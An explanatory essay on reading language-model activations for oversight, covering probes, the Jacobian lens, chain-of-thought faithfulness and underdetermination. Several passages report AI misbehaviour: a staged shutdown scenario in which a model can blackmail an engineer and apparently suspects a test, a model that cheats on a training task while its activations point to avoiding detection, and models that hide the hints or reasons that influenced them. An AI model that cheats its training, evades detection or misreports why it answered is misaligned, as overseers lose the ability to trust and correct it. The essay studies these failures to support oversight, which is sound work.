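# Reading what AI models represent when their outputs do not show it

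## What is there to read inside a model, and why would an overseer need it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In between, it computes a very large number of values, which can hold information that never appears in what it writes. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs, have built methods that turn these values into words, labels or scores. These methods can help with oversight, because a person who must judge what a model is doing may need facts that its writing does not contain.

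Given the prompt "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is", a model writes "Fe". The word "iron" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A person would probably go from 26 to iron and then from iron to Fe, and the model may do something similar, forming an internal representation of iron as an intermediate step. It may also have learned to go straight from 26 to Fe, since its training text surely included many periodic tables. The answer is the same either way, so the output doesn't show which route the model took. The example comes from WorkspaceBench, a test of methods for reading model internals. Denamganaï (2026) uses it in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* to ask what such a test can establish.

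### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually a single token, while rarer words split into several. For example, in one of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models, the last two tokens of "crookedly" are "ook" and "edly". The model takes the sequence of tokens so far and scores every entry in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. A program uses those scores to pick one entry, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs.

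Inside each round the text passes through a stack of processing stages called layers, often several dozen of them. At every token position the model maintains a vector, an ordered list of numbers that may be thousands long. This is the residual stream, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Writing $h_{\ell,t}$ for the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, each layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to what was there:

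$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + u_\ell(h_{\ell,1},\dots,h_{\ell,t})$$

At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The layers change it until, after the last one, rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix gives the scores for the next token.

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. A model with 80 layers computes 40,000 of them while reading a 500-token prompt. The model whose activations are being read is called the target model. In the chemistry example, the natural place to look is the middle layers at the final word of the prompt, "is". The earliest activation at that position encodes little more than the word "is", and the latest already favours "Fe". If the model computes a representation of iron there, it probably does so between those two layers.

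Arithmetic shows this progression more clearly. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. They applied the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the vocabulary words an activation disposes the model to say, at successive layers. None of the relevant numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the network. Then 21 reached the top of the list, followed some layers later by 42 and, near the end, by 49. This is the order the calculation requires, and neither 21 nor 42 is in the prompt or the answer.

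### Properties as directions

The entries of an activation are unlabeled, but researchers have commonly found that many properties correspond to directions in activation space, the space of all the vectors the model could compute at that point. They do not expect to find a single entry that stands for iron. A direction is a vector $v$ with as many entries as the activation $h$. The inner product $\langle v,h\rangle$, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how strongly $h$ points along $v$, and a high value suggests that the property is present.

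Researchers can find such a direction in several ways. In one method, used by Gurnee and colleagues, they prompt the model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, record the activation just before the response begins, and subtract the average activation for 100 other concepts. The result is a vector for what is particular to that concept. Researchers have found representations of things ranging from grammatical details, such as the part of speech of the current word, to the Golden Gate Bridge, desperation, and awareness of being tested.

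In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues from first principles why a model would arrange its computation this way. To evaluate "(3 + 4) * 2" in one round, the natural method needs a seven at some stage. The residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, so the seven should be somewhere in it. Similarly, in the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves basketball, Chicago and other associations at the token "Jordan", before the text has given any sign that the sport will matter. Many later computations might need "basketball", and the same applies to other basketball players, so it is efficient for all the parts of the network to share one direction for it. Nanda allows that a concept may have no shared direction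 if only one circuit produces it and only one other circuit uses it.

Concepts also do not correspond one-to-one with tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should infer "black hole" first, but a method limited to single tokens can recover only the fragment "black".

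A direction might also track a concept that plays no part in producing the answer. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues altered activations partway through the computation. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along the spider direction with one along the ant direction, and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps made the matching new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models therefore have unspoken intermediate steps that affect what they write. The failed swaps are harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its answer another way or the direction may have poorly approximated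 the one it uses.

### What the transcript leaves out

An overseer is a person, or a system acting for one, who must judge what the target model is doing. The overseer normally has the transcript, which consists of the prompt, any reasoning the model writes out before answering (its "chain of thought"), and the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says a central problem for trust in AI is that people can usually read only what a model writes, while much of its reasoning happens silently.

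Information is unverbalised when a model represents it internally but does not state it in the transcript, whether or not the model intends to hide it. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence, and over the middle of the word "crookedly" the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". Gong and colleagues compared two puzzles about people's ages, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. Their readings of the activations ranked "youngest person" highly for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" highly for the other, so the model had apparently registered the contradiction without mentioning it in its answer.

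Other omissions give an overseer more reason to worry. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and discovers something it could use for blackmail. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of the model's activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" in runs where the model had written nothing similar. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions pointed to thoughts about avoiding detection. A transcript can also omit a plan or an objective that the model acquired in training, so researchers deliberately train models with hidden objectives to see whether auditors can find them.

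A transcript can also omit the real cause of an answer, even when every word in it is accurate. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered with a single letter. On one question, the model chose B without a hint. It chose D when an added line said a Stanford professor favoured D, and B when the line said the professor favoured B. In both hinted transcripts, the model gives the letter the professor favours. But the hint changed the answer only when it favoured D, and a reader can learn this only from the run without a hint.

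The activations did contain information about the difference. Denamganaï trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, to separate the two kinds of case. On questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, it scored 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for the larger Gemma-3-12B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe could have scored fairly well just by detecting whether the hinted option was correct, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option and the others usually pointed to a right one. On the Qwen questions where this cue could not help, the probe still scored 0.84, but there were few such questions and the uncertainty ran from 0.67 to 0.96.

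Longer written reasoning helps an overseer when the model states what matters, but training partly determines whether it does. Denamganaï cites a theoretical result by Anwar and colleagues in which, under idealised assumptions, training changes how often a model states a belief without changing the belief itself. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, an overseer cannot tell from that alone whether the model doesn't believe it is being tested or believes it and doesn't say so.

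### Transcript-level and processing-level truths

These cases involve two kinds of fact. A transcript-level truth, such as that the user asked about trademark compliance, can be established from the visible text. A processing-level truth is about what the model computed, believed or planned, and the visible text is not enough to establish it. A single example can include closely related truths of both kinds.

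| Case | What the text settles | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Element 26 | The element is iron | Whether the model represented iron before writing "Fe" |
| The age puzzle | The statements contradict each other | Whether the model registered the contradiction |
| The professor's hint | The hint named D and the model answered D | Whether the hint changed the answer |
| The staged shutdown | The model never mentioned a test | Whether it represented a suspicion of one |

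The first row matters for judging any activation reader, meaning any method that turns activations into text, a label or a score. Anyone with a periodic table can get from the prompt to "iron", so Denamganaï counts targets of this kind as transcript-level. An activation reader that correctly returns "iron" may have detected the intermediate step, or it may have recovered enough of the prompt from the activation to make the same inference a person would.

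Denamganaï also gives the distinction a mathematical form, which shows where reading internals could add to oversight. Let $Y$ be whether some claim is true, $T$ the transcript up to the point of reading, $h$ the activation there and $Z$ the text that a reader produces from $h$. For a transcript-level claim,

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;h) \le I(Y;T) = H(Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the claim and $I$, mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equality holds because the transcript settles the claim and so removes all the uncertainty. The model computes $h$ from the transcript and its weights, the numbers that training fixed. Since the weights are independent of this particular conversation, whatever $h$ carries about the claim must have come through the transcript. The reader sees only $h$, so its text can carry no more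 than $h$ does. An overseer who has the transcript thus gains no new information about such claims from a reading, though a short description might still be easier to use than a long text.

No such ceiling applies to processing-level claims, because what a model computes depends on its weights as well as on the text. Someone who could work out everything the weights imply would not need the activations, since the weights and the transcript together determine them. Real overseers cannot come close to doing this, even when they have the weights on disk. For them, the activations can contain information about the weights that this transcript does not show, such as a disposition the model picked up in later training. The mathematics establishes only that the information can be there, and a given reader may fail to extract it.

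When a reading of a model's internals might tell overseers something new, they can't check it against the text. They can do so only when the text already shows the same information, which makes the reading unnecessary. In one example from Anthropic, a description of an activation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Comparing the description with the text exposes that mistake at once, but a similar mistake about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch.

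The professor's hint is an unusually favourable case because a second run without the hint provides ground truth, an independently known answer against which to score a reading. Denamganaï points out that claims about what a model plans or intends have no such second run. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for readings that a model suspects it is being tested. They cannot check these readings against ground truth because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable.

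Observing more of a model's behaviour does not necessarily show what it believes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make models accept false statements. Behavioural tests could not distinguish belief from a learned habit of going along, so the researchers used the Jacobian lens. The lens gave no sign that the model represented the statements as false, which could mean that the model accepted them or that the lens failed to detect such a representation.

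A transcript cannot confirm a reading that a model suspects a test without saying so, because the transcript will not mention a test whether the suspicion is real or the reader made it up. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore recommends treating untested claims of this sort as hypotheses and assuming that they are wrong at least as often as checkable claims.

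## What can behaviour show about what a model represents?

Suppose the model in the staged shutdown doesn't blackmail the engineer. It may have behaved well because it suspected a test, or it may be a model that would have behaved well anyway. Both explanations predict the same transcript, so the transcript gives the overseer no reason to prefer either.

A transcript records a model's inputs and outputs, but different internal computations can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. If two models agree on every input an overseer has tried, the transcripts are equally probable under either model. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when its probability differs between them, so these transcripts can't show which model the overseer has. More transcripts of inputs on which the models agree won't help.

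### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let S be the hypothesis that the model behaves well because it suspects a test, and R the hypothesis that it behaves well regardless. The overseer starts by giving S a probability of 0.3 and R a probability of 0.7. Each hypothesis predicts the good behaviour D with probability 0.99. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(S\mid D)=\frac{0.3\times 0.99}{0.3\times 0.99+0.7\times 0.99}=0.3$$

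A hundred more runs of the same scenario would leave the figure at 0.3. To change it, the overseer needs a prompt for which the hypotheses predict different behaviour, such as one so like ordinary use that the model doesn't suspect a test. Suppose the model behaves well on such a prompt 60% of the time under S but still 99% of the time under R.

| Observation | Probability under S | Probability under R | Probability of S afterwards |
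|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in the original scenario | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Good behaviour on a prompt the model takes for ordinary use | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Bad behaviour on that prompt | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Good behaviour on a prompt the model has an 80% chance of seeing through | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.28 |

If the model behaved well on ten independent prompts of the convincing kind, the probability of S would fall to about 0.003. But the overseer has to know that the model found the prompts convincing, which is the same sort of fact the overseer is trying to discover. If the overseer thinks the model probably saw through the prompt, as in the last row, good behaviour is nearly as likely under S as under R, so observing it hardly changes the probability of S.

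Even so, comparing a model's answers to well-chosen prompts can reveal a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer, and it always gave one. They then added a system prompt, a block of text that precedes the conversation, with a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus then almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The comparison shows that the formula changed the answer, but not how the model interpreted the formula. The model may have expected a reward or read the formula as an instruction that overrode the user's. Descriptions of its activations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was an alignment test, neither of which the answers could have shown.

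### Two networks that draw the same skull

Language models have far too many possible inputs for anyone to check that two of them agree on every one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture, and that picture is the network's entire behaviour.

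The researchers took one of their networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 images, and the program mutated the networks that had produced the chosen images to make the next generation. One line of descent ended in a skull. The researchers rewrote that network in a standard layered form and gave a copy of it random weights. They then trained the copy to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, and the resulting skull looks identical to the original.

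The activity of each neuron across all pixels also makes a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up its output. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes or the mouth. The trained network's pictures are a disorderly patchwork that becomes symmetric only in the final layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one change altered the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern. Kumar and colleagues call what they found in the trained network a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network handles one regularity in several separate pieces, which also interfere with unrelated regularities.

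The trained network still looked disordered when the researchers examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and when they moved the weights in random directions. It is much less clear how far the result extends to language models. Kumar and colleagues offer some hints, such as a failure of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI. The model correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. This may mean that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different things, although the error could have other causes. A later model that gets both sums right might have a single mechanism for addition, or several that all work.

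The skulls show that identical outputs can come from very different internals. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent on observed data but divergent under intervention. Changing a weight is one such intervention, and an overseer who can only supply inputs and read outputs cannot make it.

### Interpretivism and the lookup table

Some philosophers would deny that an overseer who knew everything a model would do could still be missing a fact about what it believes. Interpretivists, among whom Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett are the best known, hold that a system believes and wants whatever the best overall interpretation of it says it believes and wants. The interpretation has to fit the system's whole pattern of dispositions, meaning what it would do in any circumstances, including ones that never arise. (Lewis also gave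 weight to the causal roles of inner states, so he fits this description less neatly than the other two.)

There is a strong case for this view. A pattern of activity in a brain or network can be a belief about iron only because of how it connects to inputs, other states and actions, so anyone who claims to find beliefs by looking inside must already have tied inner patterns to behaviour. Two people can also share the belief that a shop shuts at six even though their brains store it differently, and it seems to be the same belief because of what they would both say and do about it. An interpretivist can treat the two skull networks as different wiring for one ability. Davidson compared choosing between two interpretations that fit every disposition equally well to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where neither scale is the true one.

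Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, so two systems that would behave the same way in every situation can differ in intelligence. His best-known example is an imaginary machine whose programmers have listed every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies make sense. Each time a questioner types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as an intelligent person's whatever the questioner asked, but it produces them only by looking them up.

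*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process inside it, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example does not threaten a behavioural account of intelligence. But the reply works only if the machine uses language differently from a person, and Block designed the example so that there would be no such difference in conversation.

Overseers don't have to settle this dispute to see that the lookup table lacks intermediate results. Given the sum "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it would return 49 without representing 21 or 42, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 represented both numbers while working out the answer. An interpretivist can accept this, because intermediate results are facts about a mechanism and need not be beliefs. Many of an overseer's questions are also about mechanisms, such as whether a professor's hint caused an answer.

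No language model could answer every prompt from a lookup table. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens, far more than any physical memory could list, so a model that handles most sensible prompts must be computing its replies. It could still have stored particular answers, such as "Fe" for the chemical symbol of element 26.

A finite sample of behaviour is not enough on either view. For Block, even a complete record of what a system would do does not settle how it processes information. For the interpretivist a complete record would be enough, but nobody has one, and given the same number, a million test prompts would cover only a tiny fraction of it. The sample would also be skewed, because every prompt in it is a test and the overseer wants to know how the model acts when it believes nobody is testing it. S and R differ on exactly this point, so an interpretivist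 can agree that there is a fact to find. Internal evidence is still useful on this view because it may indicate what a model would do in circumstances that nobody has tried.

### Written reasoning is also behaviour

A model's chain of thought is also an output, generated one token at a time like its answer. It may look like an explanation of the answer, but experiments are needed to find out whether it mentions what influenced that answer.

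Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test. They gave models multiple-choice questions from two standard collections, with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The six kinds of hint included an authority's opinion, an answer key embedded in the question's metadata, and an answer supposedly obtained without authorisation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, had increased the use of hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

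Young then ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind. A hint switched the answer to its target in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more:

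| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% |
| What the automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the new judge had a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. The judging method did affect the results. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and then used a panel of three models, put the overall rate at 82.6%, and for one model it gave 98.9% where the first judge gave 68.3%. Each version of a question ran only once, so some answers may also have switched by chance.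 The two studies support the claim that reasoning models often omit what influenced them, but they can't establish a general rate.

An overseer who can read a model's reasoning is also more likely to see the hint mentioned than one who sees only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers.

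In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to treating an unmentioned hint as proof that the reasoning misrepresents the computation. They argue that any written account of such a large calculation must leave things out, so the text may be incomplete without being false. To test this, they sampled many reasoning texts for each hinted question. With the professor's hint, gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 texts. For hints in metadata or visual marks, further sampling made little difference. They also replaced reasoning that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the text had been contributing to them. But an overseer who reads only one transcript, and that transcript omits the hint, won't learn about the hint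 from it, whether the text is false or just incomplete.

Most models in use today act as agents that search files, call tools and read the results, so the influences on them are often less conspicuous than a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing a cue to someone's preferences, such as their politics or ethical outlook. The cue was in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history.

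Gema and colleagues measured how often a model's answer followed the preference even though its reasoning recorded no decision to do so. If a model follows the preference in half of all cases and records the decision in 60% of those, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%. For all 15 models, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue text appeared in a tool result than when the same text appeared in a user message. Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but they couldn't eliminate it.

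A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, also read the transcripts and judged whether the answer had been adapted to a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Access to the reasoning accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 of that score for cues in the user's message, and made no detectable difference for cues in tool results. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between the two kinds of cue. An instruction to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models, but on four of those mainly by making them less forthcoming about the user's message.

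A model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy when it suggests deception than when it suggests honesty. In an experiment in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read another model's reasoning, cut off just before it revealed whether the model would recommend honesty or deception, and predicted which it would be. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest endings and about 53% of the deceptive ones. Half the sample was deceptive, so by these figures a prediction of deception would be correct about 95% of the time and a prediction of honesty only about 67%. A prediction of deception would therefore be informative, although the paper treats the 53% figure as no better than chance.

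### Asking the model

An overseer can also ask the model directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this with a cause they had planted. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the model's private reasoning, worded as the model's own thought, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. Some reasons were plausible, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The share of lists that included the expected item fell to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

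The researchers next asked each model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

The models often gave a different explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These rates cover all 30,000 runs with an inserted reason, including those in which the model had named the item anyway and so had nothing to disclose. If none of those runs counted as a disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate would be about 63% for plausible reasons but still only about 7% for extreme ones. The more robust finding is therefore that all three models were much less likely to disclose a reason that made them look bad, even though it was written out in their own reasoning. An overseer with access to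 that reasoning could have read the cause there, but could not check for an unverbalised cause in this way.

The obvious way to check whether a model suspected it was being tested is to ask it afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to read the activations instead. First, a model answering a follow-up question has the whole conversation in its context, so it may connect clues that it hadn't connected when writing its response. It could then judge the conversation correctly but misreport its earlier state. Second, a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They suspect that a description based on one activation leaves less room for new inference, and that a describer trained to capture the whole activation might report what the target model would conceal. Neither advantage is certain, and they add that a simple probe may have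 both. Researchers have also trained models to report on themselves more accurately, but these reports are still outputs.

A model's silence is also hard to interpret if, as in the result by Anwar and colleagues (September 2026), training changes how often the model states a belief without changing the belief itself. Suppose, for example, that the overseer gives a probability of 0.3 that the model suspects a test, that a model with this suspicion mentions it 40% of the time, and that a model without it never does. Silence then lowers the probability to 0.20. If training cuts the rate of mentions to 4% but leaves the model just as suspicious, silence lowers the probability only to 0.29, so the overseer learns almost nothing from it.

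### What the weights already determine

The weights and the transcript together determine the activations, and Denamganaï works out what follows for an overseer who knows the weights. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $T$ for the transcript up to some position, and $H$ for the activations at every layer and every position so far. The first layer's vectors encode the tokens, so anyone who knows $\theta$ can also recover $T$ from $H$. Given the weights, each can be calculated from the other, and for any claim $Y$ about the model they carry the same information:

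$$I(Y;H\mid\theta)=I(Y;T\mid\theta)$$

An overseer who knew the weights and had unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from the activations beyond what the transcript supplies. An overseer who doesn't know the weights can learn more from the activations. Suppose that S and R each correspond to one particular set of weights, so that knowing the weights would settle which is true, and that both sets make the observed transcript equally likely. If one of them has a prior probability of 0.3, the overseer starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which is true. The transcript removes none of this uncertainty, but the activations remove all of it if the overseer can tell apart those produced by the two sets of weights.

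An overseer can have the weights on disk without knowing them in this sense. Mutual information counts everything that a reader with unlimited computation could extract, so by that measure a large number contains its prime factors, even if finding them is impractical. Denamganaï allows that, for readers with limited computation, a description can make a fact easier to use than it was in the activation. Internals therefore help all current overseers, because none can exploit the weights directly.

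The equality also concerns all the activations, whereas a description is usually based on one activation vector. The next layer at that position also uses activations from earlier positions, so one vector may not contain everything that affects the answer. Reading more vectors raises the limit on what an activation reader could report but doesn't guarantee that it will report more. We also can't tell from the equation which pattern in those vectors would count as a suspicion of being tested.

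## When does an internal state count as representing something?

When researchers write that a model represents being tested, they could mean one of three things. They may mean only that the property is decodable, which means a classifier could tell from the activations whether a conversation is a test. They may mean that the model uses those activations as a sign of a test, so it would act differently if the activations indicated ordinary use. Or they may mean that the model believes it is being tested.

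Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a model is reading a story in which a spy suspects a trap. A classifier could probably decode the suspicion from the model's activations, and the model may well use it to predict what the spy says next. It doesn't follow that the model suspects anything about its own situation.

To show that a property is decodable from a model's activations, a researcher needs labelled examples and a classifier that gets new ones right. To show that the model uses this information, the researcher needs to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. To show that the state is a belief, the researcher also needs evidence that it functions as one, for example that the model also represents what the belief implies as true and that the state informs whatever decisions depend on it.

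### Linear probes

Researchers usually test decodability with a linear probe, which scores an activation by how far it points along one direction. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained such probes to tell true sentences from false ones. If $h$ is an activation and $\mu$ is the average activation in the training set, the probe's probability that the sentence is true is

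$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(\langle w,\,h-\mu\rangle\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$, one for each entry of the activation, until the probabilities fit the labels. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0, 0.88 for 2 and 0.12 for −2.

A hypothetical model whose activations have two entries shows what can go wrong. The first entry records whether a sentence pairs a city with its own country, and the second records whether the sentence is true. The average activation is (5, 3). "Paris is in France" produces (6, 4) and "Paris is in Australia" produces (4, 2), so subtracting the average leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1). "Paris is not in Australia" produces (4, 4), which leaves (−1, 1), because the sentence pairs Paris with the wrong country but is true.

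| Probe weights | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is in Australia" | "Paris is not in Australia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

All three probes do equally well on the sentences without "not", so training on those alone can't single out the probe that tracks truth.

Poulis and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers. They trained a probe at each layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and scored it by the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. From layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. This problem disappeared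 in the middle layers.

### Why decodability is weak evidence

A probe also has its own weights, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading out something the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags and trained probes to predict those. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these random tags, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

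| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest network's 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, since the same network could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

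A control task can't detect a probe that reads the wrong property. The probe with weights (2, 0) in the invented model doesn't memorise anything, but it tracks matching places instead of truth. A probe may also find only what was obvious from the input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by measuring what an activation adds to a baseline, such as the identity of the word. The natural baseline for an overseer is the transcript. If a probe meant to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested responds only to the word "blackmail" in the prompt, a text search would work just as well.

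### Testing for use

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. By Harding's criteria, that explanation holds only if BERT's activations carry information about parts of speech (information) and BERT uses that information when it judges grammar (use). It must also be possible for an activation to misrepresent a word's part of speech (misrepresentation). This last criterion separates representations from mere traces such as smoke, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it.

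A successful probe is enough for the information criterion. If $Z$ is the property,

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

and the probe's expected loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. If half the sentences are true, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about truth.

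To test use, researchers change the activation. Ablation removes the information. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, it can set the activation's position along $v$ to the average, while steering pushes the activation along $v$ by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{ablated}}=h-\langle v,\,h-\mu\rangle\,v,\qquad h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha v$$

In the invented model, ablating the first entry turns (6, 4) into (5, 4). If the model still labels "Paris is in France" as true, the label didn't depend on that entry. The spider-to-ant swap in Claude was a similar test.

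Harding requires an ablation to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activation, and to leave probes for all other properties unchanged. In "The man with the children waves at us", BERT scores "waves" higher than "wave", perhaps because it represents "man" as singular. If an ablation aimed at grammatical number also disrupts BERT's analysis of the sentence, a worse answer doesn't show that BERT was using number. A similar test applies to misrepresentation. If BERT represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activation towards "noun" and changing nothing else should improve its output for the sentence.

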